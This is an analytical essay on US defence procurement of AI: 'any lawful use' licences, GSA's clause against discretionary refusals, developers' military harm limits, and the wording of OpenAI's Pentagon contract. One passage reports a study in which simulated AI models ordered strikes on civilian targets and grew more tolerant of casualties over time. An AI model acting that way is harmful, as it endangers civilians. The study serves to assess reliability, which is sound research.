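The justices in *Carpenter* did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it bought. Civil-liberties lawyers disagree. If the unit in Texas had a licence for any lawful use, its lawyers would probably approve the search, and a developer that thought a warrant was required could not show from the contract that its view should prevail.

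The phrase "any lawful use" contains no procedure for resolving disagreements over what is lawful. In practice the customer's lawyers decide first, sometimes in opinions that the developer never sees, and the model keeps answering requests in the meantime. A supplier can bring a contract dispute, but the standard terms for federal purchases of commercial products require the supplier to keep performing until the dispute is over. The Pentagon also buys AI through more flexible agreements that let the parties negotiate how disputes are handled, so a developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a right to suspend service.

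A court can reject the government's reading of "lawful", so the word does not mean whatever the customer says it means. Officials who know this have a reason to be careful. But someone who knows about the search has to bring a case, and a court has to hear it. Until that happens, the contract in effect permits every use that the Pentagon's lawyers are willing to defend.

### What follows if a use proves unlawful

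If a court rules three years later that the search in Texas violated the Fourth Amendment, then the licence never covered the search, and the Pentagon broke the contract as well as the law. The usual remedy for breach of a federal contract is money, but the developer would struggle to show any loss. The search harmed the people of the town, who are not parties to the contract and in most cases could not sue under it.

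A soldier who commits a war crime can go to prison, and a court can sometimes order officials to stop an unconstitutional programme, whether or not a contract has a lawful-use clause. The clause adds something only if the parties attach a consequence to a breach, such as the developer's right to end the contract, and only if the developer can find out about a breach.

### The General Services Administration's clause

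The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use to buy goods and services, tried to extend a lawful-use licence well beyond the Pentagon. On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, it released a draft clause for AI purchases. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy, including the developer's policy when another company supplied the model.

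GSA's draft also covered refusals, which Hegseth's clause did not clearly address. Under the draft, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft specified that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

Those two sentences are hard to reconcile. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interpreted the rule as affecting filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is running and go beyond what the law requires. A supplier can switch off a separate filter, but a trained refusal is in the weights, which GSA had promised to leave alone. A model that refused because of its training might still break the rule. GSA probably wanted suppliers to remove their filters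 and accepted that some refusals would remain, but suppliers could not have been sure of that from the draft.

Like the memorandum, the draft left the four questions about "lawful" open. GSA did not define the word, fix a date or name anyone to decide disputed cases. The draft set out consequences for suppliers but none for an agency that used a model illegally. An agency could suspend a system that performed badly, and a supplier that lost its contract for breaking the rules on ideological neutrality would have to pay reasonable costs of removing its system.

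A supplier would also have had little chance of discovering such a use. GSA demanded "eyes off" handling of government data, which limited human review to what was strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents. Suppliers could not use this data, which was defined to include logs, to inform business decisions. Taken literally, these terms would have barred a company that found evidence of an illegal use in its logs from relying on it when deciding whether to renew the contract.

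The only exception was in the draft's last paragraph, which allowed an agency and a supplier to "supplement or revise" the licence terms for a particular order if both agreed. A supplier could therefore have added a harm limit to an order only with the agency's consent.

Advocacy groups and industry resisted the draft. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) conceded that a standard of any lawful use "may sound reasonable" but expressed "grave concerns" about the proposal. On 17 June, GSA invited comments on a rewritten version in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

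GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence from its proposed AI contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work defined in each contract or order, and only the functions the supplier offered commercially. That account does not mention the ban on discretionary refusals, so it is less clear whether GSA dropped that too.

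GSA issued the clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations that it can adopt before formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new solicitations from 19 October. Officials may also add it to existing contracts.

This version very probably does not bring back the lawful-purpose licence. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) details the changes since June, including several on intellectual property, and does not mention the licence. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) does not mention it either. Both articles advise suppliers, who objected strongly to the March draft, so they would probably have mentioned the return of its broadest demand.

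The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, as Mondaq points out. It also lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, whereas in June GSA had tied suspension to poor performance. A narrower licence, though, leaves fewer conflicts for the clause to resolve. For example, a developer's ban on autonomous weapons conflicts with a licence for any lawful purpose but not with a licence to summarise benefit claims.

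Unlike the lawful-use standard or a harm limit, a licence limited to the scope of work confines the customer to the job for which it bought the model. An agency that bought a model to draft letters could not start using it to screen travellers' messages without a new agreement, even if the screening was legal and the developer had no objection. The protection depends on how narrowly the job is described. A description such as "support for all departmental missions" would permit almost any lawful use.

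GSA's retreat did not cancel Hegseth's order. The September clause governs contracts that GSA awards or manages, and the Pentagon also buys AI under its own contracts.

### Terms used by other public buyers

Few governments publish the terms on which their armed forces license AI models, so any comparison has to rely mostly on policies and model contracts. NATO announced in 2025 that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that uses AI to support military planning and targeting, but the announcement did not set out the licence. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require applications to comply with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law as applicable. This specifies which law counts more clearly than Hegseth did. The members also committed to reliability and to being able to disengage or deactivate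 a system that behaves in unintended ways, neither of which follows from legality alone. But these are political commitments by the customers, which a developer could not enforce as terms of a sale.

Model clauses written for European public bodies are closer to GSA's later drafts, because the buyer describes the system's intended use in an annex to the contract. The European clauses are designed around the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry could still use the clauses when buying such systems, but complying with the Act would not be a reason to.

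## What a developer's harm limit covers

A developer that will not license its AI for every lawful use must state which uses it forbids. The wording determines how much of an army's work the ban covers, and the reason behind that wording affects how long the ban is likely to last.

### Fields, effects, named uses and reliability

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". Biddle (2024) reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* that the phrase appeared in a list of activities with a "high risk of physical harm", beside "weapons development". A ban on a whole field is easy to apply when the customer is an army, but it can also block military work that hurts nobody, and it doesn't cover a police force that does the same things an army does.

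OpenAI said it made the change to avoid banning harmless work. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software. According to Army Technology, the spokesperson added that it was "not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed". That is a fair complaint about the word "military", but OpenAI could have resolved it with a narrow exception for cyber defence instead of deleting the phrase.

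OpenAI kept a rule against using the service to harm oneself or others, with weapons development as an example. The rule limits an effect, since it depends on what happens to people and not on who the customer is. Taken literally, it would rule out most combat. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reports that company spokesperson Niko Felix would not comment on whether it generally excluded military use.

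Google adopted the best-known effect limit in June 2018, when it promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to identify objects in drone footage. Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect in June 2024, similarly banned work on weapons and other "systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life".

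Project Maven also shows why such limits are hard to apply. Software that labels vehicles in video doesn't itself injure anyone, and officers may use the labels either to choose a target or to call off a strike on a bus. Unlike a missile, a general-purpose model has no obvious main purpose, so a developer could sell a great deal of help with targeting and still claim to respect such a limit. Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI.

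Anthropic's two bans for the Pentagon prohibit particular uses, however much harm those uses would cause, and allow all others, including uses that kill. Anthropic never claimed that the bans tracked the amount of harm. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed operational planning among the tasks for which the military already used Claude. Under the bans, a headquarters could use Claude to plan an air raid that would kill hundreds of soldiers, as long as people decided on the attack, but it could not put Claude in control of a drone that would find and kill one soldier by itself.

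A developer can also forbid a task because the model does it badly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Anthropic's description of its forbidden uses as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A limit based on poor reliability still has to specify the task it forbids. The ban on autonomous weapons, for example, covers a specific use and is based largely on doubts about reliability.

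A developer could include a reliability threshold in the clause. For example, the clause might forbid a customer from using the model to identify targets until the model misidentifies fewer than one vehicle in a thousand in an agreed test. Neither Amodei's statement nor OpenAI's published principles contain such a threshold.

### Anthropic's commercial and defence terms

Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers are much stricter than those it offered the Pentagon. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that its prohibitions do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so an army may be a customer, but it could use Claude for little combat work.

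Users may not develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or mount weapons on drones. They also may not track people by their location, communications or associations without consent, and Anthropic gives battlefield management as an example of such tracking. Read literally, the tracking rule bars a headquarters from using commercial Claude to plot enemy soldiers' positions on a map, even if nobody fires at them.

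Anthropic has had its rule on battlefield management since at least September 2023, when its policy listed the rule among bans on covert tracking. The company expanded its weapons rule more recently. In March 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon, the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas recorded the earlier weapons clause in *Anthropic Usage Policy*. That clause banned designing weapons and developing "weaponization and delivery processes", but didn't mention fire control or engagement.

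The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reported that Anthropic added those words in the autumn because people had repeatedly tried to use Claude to develop control software for weapons. The new clause also covers systems that deliver "lethal or destructive force", whereas the old one referred to harm to human life, so a bomb intended only for empty bridges now plainly counts.

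The defence version, by contrast, became more permissive. Anthropic's first exceptions for government agencies, announced in June 2024, allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons work and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations.

Those permissions would be of little use to a customer on the commercial terms. Commercial customers may break into a computer system only if its owner has authorised it, so they could not attack an enemy air force's radar network. An analyst who used commercial Claude to trace a foreign general's contacts from intercepted messages would be tracking him without his consent.

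Anthropic's commercial policy allows it to tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the potential harm. Anthropic can therefore allow a military cyber command to use its AI to break into a foreign network while forbidding a private company to do the same. Harm limits are less independent of the law than their definition suggests, since a developer may treat an act as less harmful when the law authorizes the customer to do it.

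### OpenAI's principles and other developers' policies

OpenAI addressed the subject again on 8 July 2026 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), a five-page statement of principles for work on national security and law enforcement. The principles apply to its existing work with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. It treats the use of force as one kind of high-stakes decision.

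The part on evading the law includes genocide and war crimes, which are already illegal. The part on high-stakes decisions is stricter than many laws. It rules out a system that automatically determines whether someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention, however accurate it is.

For the use of force, OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the constraints on the system, but not "a human decision on every discrete system action". It applies heightened scrutiny to uses related to targeting without generally banning them, and it rejects a general distinction between offensive and defensive operations.

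Suppose an officer authorises a group of drones to find and destroy tanks in an uninhabited valley for two hours. OpenAI's principles could allow this, because the officer has set the target type, the area and the time. Anthropic's ban would very probably forbid it, because the drones select and attack the tanks themselves. OpenAI's position is close to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and both rely on the word "appropriate". OpenAI's principles therefore add little to current American policy on weapons, though they would remain in place if the Pentagon repealed the directive.

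When OpenAI announced the principles, it also repeated a shorter restriction from its Pentagon contract, which bars the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gave the ban in that form in late November. On an ordinary reading, the shorter restriction conflicts with the principles, because it would exclude the drones in the valley if an OpenAI model controlled them. OpenAI considers the two consistent.

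OpenAI expects the principles to become clearer as it applies them, and compares this process to common law, in which judges develop rules by deciding cases. The comparison is somewhat generous, because common-law courts publish their judgments, while OpenAI has promised to share its precedents within the company.

OpenAI's separate usage policy for ordinary customers bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. It also forbids use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence without the company's approval. OpenAI's rules thus restrict a whole field again, but by requiring review rather than banning it outright.

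Google removed its ban on military use in February 2025, and Meta kept a ban in the public policy for its Llama models while exempting American national-security agencies and their contractors. Drinkall (2025) therefore simplifies slightly in writing, in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all quietly removed their bans in 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bans work on weapons of mass destruction but not military use in general. Mistral, a French developer, has an agreement to supply France's armed forces. Companies revise their policies often, so the dates of these texts matter, especially for those from 2025.

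| Developer | Text and date | Position on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial usage policy, 12 November 2026 | Bans weapons work, including targeting and fire control; allows separate terms for some governments |
| OpenAI | National-security principles, 8 July 2026 | No general ban on targeting or offensive operations; requires appropriate human judgment over force; excludes mass domestic surveillance |
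| Google | AI principles, revised February 2025 | No list of forbidden applications; commits Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
| Meta | Llama 4 acceptable use policy, April 2025 | Bans military, warfare and espionage uses; exemption for US national-security agencies and contractors since November 2024 |
| xAI | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Bans developing biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction |
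| Mistral | Framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry, announced January 2026 | Supplies models to the armed forces; the licence terms are not public |

### How the reasons for a limit change with time

Anthropic defended its two bans on different grounds. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He had also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, which suggests that he did not think such weapons wrong in themselves.

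An objection based on reliability weakens as models improve. In a hypothetical test, trained soldiers mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one 2% of the time, and a model does so 5% of the time. If the model's successor makes the mistake only 1% of the time, a developer that objected solely to the error rate no longer has a reason to refuse. But unless the parties have written the test into the contract, the ban stays until the developer agrees to remove it, and the developer may dispute whether the test resembles a real battlefield.

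A finding of reliability also applies only to the model that was tested. A later model could do worse at the same task, and the objection would then apply again.

Drinkall's experiment is an example of the evidence for a reliability limit. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, chose military actions over many turns. All three selected civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models' average score for tolerated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

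These results would have justified keeping those models away from unsupervised targeting in 2025. They are weak evidence about any model in use now, and Drinkall explicitly does not claim to predict how systems adapted for the military behave. The gap between the models is more informative. If one model orders nearly four times as many civilian strikes as another, a reliability limit may be sensible for the first model's developer but too strict for the second's.

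Anthropic's concerns about weapons also went beyond reliability. Amodei argued that fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight and that the necessary guardrails do not exist today. A more accurate model would not supply them. In January 2026 he had published an essay that, according to the district court, discussed the need for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A Pentagon official who read the essay could reasonably have doubted that a good test result would resolve the dispute.

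Amodei's main objection to surveillance grows stronger as models improve. His example was the government's power to buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and more capable models do this better. Anthropic also had a secondary worry about reliability, that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Better models might resolve that worry without resolving the main objection.

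Amodei's other argument, that the law has not caught up with AI, would no longer apply if Congress debated such surveillance and expressly approved it. He could still object that the practice was undemocratic.

A developer can drop a harm limit even when the moral objection behind it still applies. Google's 2018 pledge concerned the purpose of a technology, so better models could not have resolved the objection, but Google dropped the pledge anyway. How long a harm limit lasts therefore depends on the developer's incentives as well as its reasons.

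### The undefined words

The public versions of these limits give little or no definition of several important words. Each word clearly covers some cases, but whether it covers others is uncertain. Amodei sent the Pentagon a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails in January 2026, but the company and its critics have mostly argued about the short public versions.

"Fully" is the best-defined word. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The ban plainly covers a drone that searches a town for armed men and shoots them without asking anyone. It is unclear whether the ban covers a drone that shows its operator each target and fires unless she objects within five seconds. She can stop the drone, so she is not entirely out of the loop. But it attacks if she does nothing,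 which will often happen if she is watching forty drones at once.

The district court quotes the weapons ban as covering "lethal autonomous warfare", while Amodei's phrase, "fully autonomous weapons", leaves out "lethal". Both versions cover an unmanned gun that picks out and shoots infantry. Amodei's wording would also forbid Claude to run an automatic system that shoots down drones over a city. The version the court quotes might not, because that system aims only at machines, although the wreckage could kill someone in the street. The difference matters because defence against drones leaves people very little time to decide, so it is one of the tasks militaries most want to automate.

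Using a model to combine the phone locations, browsing histories and contacts of everyone in a large city is clearly "mass" surveillance. Suppose instead that an agency uses a model to search three million travel records for twelve people who fit a suspect's description. This is mass surveillance if "mass" refers to the data the model reads, but not if it refers to the people whom officials then investigate. Most of the privacy argument concerns the reading of the data, which favours the stricter interpretation, but an investigator could fairly say that she was looking for only one man.

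OpenAI's definition does not settle the case. OpenAI opposes domestic use of its models for "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. A statute could authorise the search of the travel records, and a rule that officials delete the other records within a day would constrain it. The definition also covers some acts against a single person, such as retaliation against a journalist for lawful reporting.

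"Domestic" can refer to a place or to a nationality. Using a model to map the movements of American citizens in an American town is domestic surveillance on either reading, but the readings differ for a foreign student in Ohio. Anthropic's ban on the mass surveillance of "Americans" does not obviously protect her, though its ban on "mass domestic surveillance" seems to. OpenAI's principles clearly do, because they cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an added contract term that protects "U.S. persons", a legal category that generally includes citizens and permanent residents but not someone on a student visa. An American who lives in Berlin is a U.S. person, but a limit defined by place may not protect him.

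OpenAI bans the use of its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. A model that chooses a target and sends the command to attack is directing the weapon. It is less clear whether a model does so when it assigns each drone a search area and the drone's own software selects the targets. The model has sent no command to fire, but it has largely determined who is in danger. In the contract wording that OpenAI released, the ban covers only cases in which the system would "independently direct" such weapons, so the use might fall outside the ban if an officer approved the search areas each morning. OpenAI could remove the doubt by banning any output that a weapon acts on before a person has read it, but that rule would also prevent a model from sending the drones a weather forecast.

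## Contract clauses that limit use by citing the law

OpenAI's public bans leave out conditions that appear in the matching terms of its Pentagon contract. The company publicly rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract rules this out only where a law, regulation or official policy already requires human control. This is a limit by reference to law, and it prohibits nothing that existing rules allow. Similarly, if a lease banned pets "wherever the law prohibits them", a tenant who obeyed the law could never break the ban.

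This form suited both parties because OpenAI could show its critics a clause about autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could keep the permission it had insisted on for all lawful uses. Anthropic had objected to softened wording in its own talks. Pentagon drafts repeatedly qualified their commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", according to reporting in the Atlantic that The Decoder summarised. Anthropic wanted "hard limits", as its spokesperson put it in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

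### The February clauses

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February 2026, a day after it reached the deal, and two more sentences on 2 March. The company chose these extracts from a longer document.

The first sentence licenses the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided that each use also respects applicable law, the department's operational requirements and established protocols for safety and oversight. Applicable law adds nothing to "lawful", and operational requirements are whatever the Pentagon needs, so only the protocols could exclude a lawful use. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, object that no such protocols exist yet and that the military could probably write its own. Their first claim goes slightly too far, because the senior review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy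 on autonomous weapons, could count as an oversight protocol, although the Pentagon created that review and can change it.

The next sentence bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It therefore forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy forbids. It also makes a breach of policy a breach of contract, which the word "lawful" alone probably would not. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms, so the reference to policy gives the company another ground to do so.

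Even that addition may be small, because Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, which is looser than human control. Suppose the Army wants an OpenAI model to direct a drone that hunts armoured vehicles by itself. If senior officials have approved the drone, the Pentagon can argue that no policy requires human control of it, so the ban does not apply. If the Army skipped the senior review, it broke the directive, but the rule it broke requires approval, not human control. The weapons sentence might not cover the drone in that case either, and OpenAI would have to rely on the vague reference to oversight protocols.

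Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the principle behind the deal as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). An officer can be responsible for a weapon she no longer controls after launching it. Altman's phrase is therefore compatible with the clause, but it is a weaker commitment than many listeners may have assumed.

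The contract's sentence on weapons also covers other high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". If a regulation requires an officer to approve revoking a security clearance, the model may not revoke one by itself unless the Pentagon deletes that requirement. OpenAI's public red line on automated decisions gives "social credit" systems as an example, but the contract sentence would allow such a system unless some law, regulation or policy required a person to approve the scores.

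The paragraph ends by citing Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, and stating that under the directive, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of current policy that creates no duty under the contract. The word "must" and the exact date are some evidence against their reading, although lawyers also date their citations out of habit. Even if OpenAI won this argument, it would have secured only a duty to test, and a weapon that passed the tests could still fire without human involvement.

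The second paragraph, on intelligence and policing, requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and applicable Pentagon directives, all of which already bound the Pentagon. Such a clause is also unclear wherever those laws are unclear. In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a commentator's blog post, points out that a customer limited to lawful purposes does not breach the contract by doing something that is only arguably illegal.

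The same paragraph bans "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The wording is ungrammatical, but it most likely means that monitoring within the listed authorities counts as constrained. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported critics' worry that the word "private" leaves out analysis of public information, which can also amount to mass surveillance.

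Finally, the contract forbids use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", so it still allows any such use that is legal. The Act, passed in 1878, restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law.

Several lawyers concluded that the February text added very little. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that beyond obeying the law, the Pentagon had agreed only to follow its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who called the wording after "all lawful use" largely "window dressing". Howard and Versweyveld quote both. The lawyers' criticism is mostly right about these two paragraphs.

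### The March additions

The critics' complaints about the February text helped to change it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract. Its sources said on 3 March that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision.

The first new sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", names the Fourth Amendment and two surveillance statutes, and then provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A lawyer could read the opening words as a condition, so that the ban covers only surveillance the law already forbids. A lawyer could also read them as only a statement that the ban agrees with the law, in which case the ban applies whether or not the law already forbids the surveillance.

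The second sentence supports reading the clause as a ban that applies even where the law allows surveillance. In it, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Defense Intelligence Agency took the view in 2021 that it needed no warrant for location data it bought. If the clause covered only illegal surveillance, Pentagon lawyers who shared that view could approve the purchases it mentions, so mentioning them would achieve little.

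This March wording also directly addresses an objection in Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous non-lawyers who consulted an expert in national security law. They could find nothing in OpenAI's contract to stop the Pentagon from using ChatGPT to analyse data about Americans that it bought from companies.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for treating the opening as a condition. The new text does not contain the word "mass", so if it were read as an independent ban, it would protect even a single suspect. Military investigators could not use the model to read the messages of a soldier suspected of spying, even with a court's permission. The Pentagon may not have meant to give up this use.

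But the concession would limit the Pentagon less than it first appears to. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, cannot use its services without a new agreement, and those agencies do much of the surveillance at issue. The March text probably does forbid something lawful, though a court could disagree. Even then, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow a unit to collect data about Americans while pursuing someone else.

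The exclusion of intelligence agencies doesn't depend on surveillance law, which would make it a stronger restriction than most of the quoted clauses. But it appears in OpenAI's summary of what the Pentagon "affirmed", not in the contract language the company quotes.

### When the law changes after signature

OpenAI says the contract's limits would stay the same if the government relaxed the law. In its FAQ, the company says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that after any change, "use of our systems must still remain aligned with the current standards".

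A user on X asked whether the Pentagon also understood "applicable law" to mean the law on the date of signature. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, replied that "we intended it to mean" exactly that. Her reply described OpenAI's intention and did not address the Pentagon's understanding.

Howard and Versweyveld think Mulligan's reading is wrong. They argue that parties who want to hold a contract to the law as it stood on a given date write a freezing clause, which is found mainly in international investment agreements, and that the published text has none. They also rely on *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, a 1996 Supreme Court case about savings institutions whose contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes". They say the Court read this phrase to include statutes Congress passed later. OpenAI's wording, "consistent with applicable law", is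 very similar.

Their other argument, that a government cannot contract away its power to make law, is weaker here. One of their examples is the Mottleys, a couple who received free lifetime rail passes in 1871 as a settlement for injuries. Congress later banned such passes, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement. The case shows that a contract cannot keep something legal after Congress bans it, but OpenAI wants a contract to keep a restriction in force after the government drops it. If the Pentagon promised to keep following its 2023 weapons policy when it used OpenAI's models, that promise would not stop Congress from passing laws.

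*Winstar* gives such a promise some support. Congress was free to change the rules for savings institutions, but the Court held the government liable for breaking its regulators' promises to them. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a freezing clause would survive in a federal contract, because the government is generally not liable when its public and general acts interfere with its own agreements. That doctrine more clearly covers a new statute than a Pentagon decision to rewrite its own directive.

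OpenAI could have asked for a promise to follow the rules as they stood in February 2026, which might have had some value. The contract language it published contains no such promise, apart from citing Directive 3000.09 by date. The March ban on surveillance is less exposed to later changes in the law, if it applies independently of the laws cited.

### What OpenAI says protects it beyond the text

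OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that the contract is only one layer of protection. The company says it supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". The safety systems include classifiers that flag or block certain requests. OpenAI says its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. If this description is accurate, OpenAI has a way to detect misuse that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov.

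OpenAI says the cloud rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. That is correct, although an enemy could cut off either one by jamming the connection. Supplying models only through the cloud therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical but does not rule out all of them.

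The safety systems could matter more. A classifier that blocked only illegal requests would help OpenAI detect breaches, but it would not narrow what the Pentagon may do. To add a limit, it would have to block some lawful requests, and the Pentagon could then complain that it was not getting the "all lawful purposes" it had paid for. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over these systems. According to the guest post, Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has suggested that they may block some lawful uses. A right to block lawful uses would turn the safety systems into a harm limit, but the published contract language has no clause granting one.

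The published language does not mention the cloud or the cleared staff either. For all three layers, outsiders have OpenAI's description but no contract text. The expert consulted for the guest post was very sceptical that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI staff meaningfully involved in sensitive work.

### The contracts released in September

In March, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon would release the contract, The Intercept (2026) reported. The outlet then sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages cover the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

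The reported terms mostly set out what the companies must do. All four agreements provide for information sharing. They also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of future models, according to an extract in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Neither term restricts the Pentagon's use of a model, so they aren't evidence of whether Google or xAI accepted a clause like OpenAI's.

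By 8 September, OpenAI's contract, signed on 27 February, was the only one for classified networks that the government had released. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal". This interpretation fits the February paragraphs better than the March additions.

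Another released document, labelled version P00003 of the prototype agreement, is relevant to OpenAI's claims about its safety systems. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denies ever agreeing to those words. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed them in a draft and removed them after OpenAI objected. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

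The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a version numbered P00003 that day. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation within hours and said days later that the document was not the final version. The February contract for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

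These documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse, but there is no proof that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The final contract text would settle this, and neither party had produced it when The Intercept published its article.

### Terms reported for Google and xAI

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies for its classified networks, among them Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use" (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). OpenAI said its deal was the one it had already announced. Oracle later joined the list. According to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, the seven companies other than OpenAI "presumably" accepted OpenAI's terms, but this is a guess, as the companies have not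 published the contracts.

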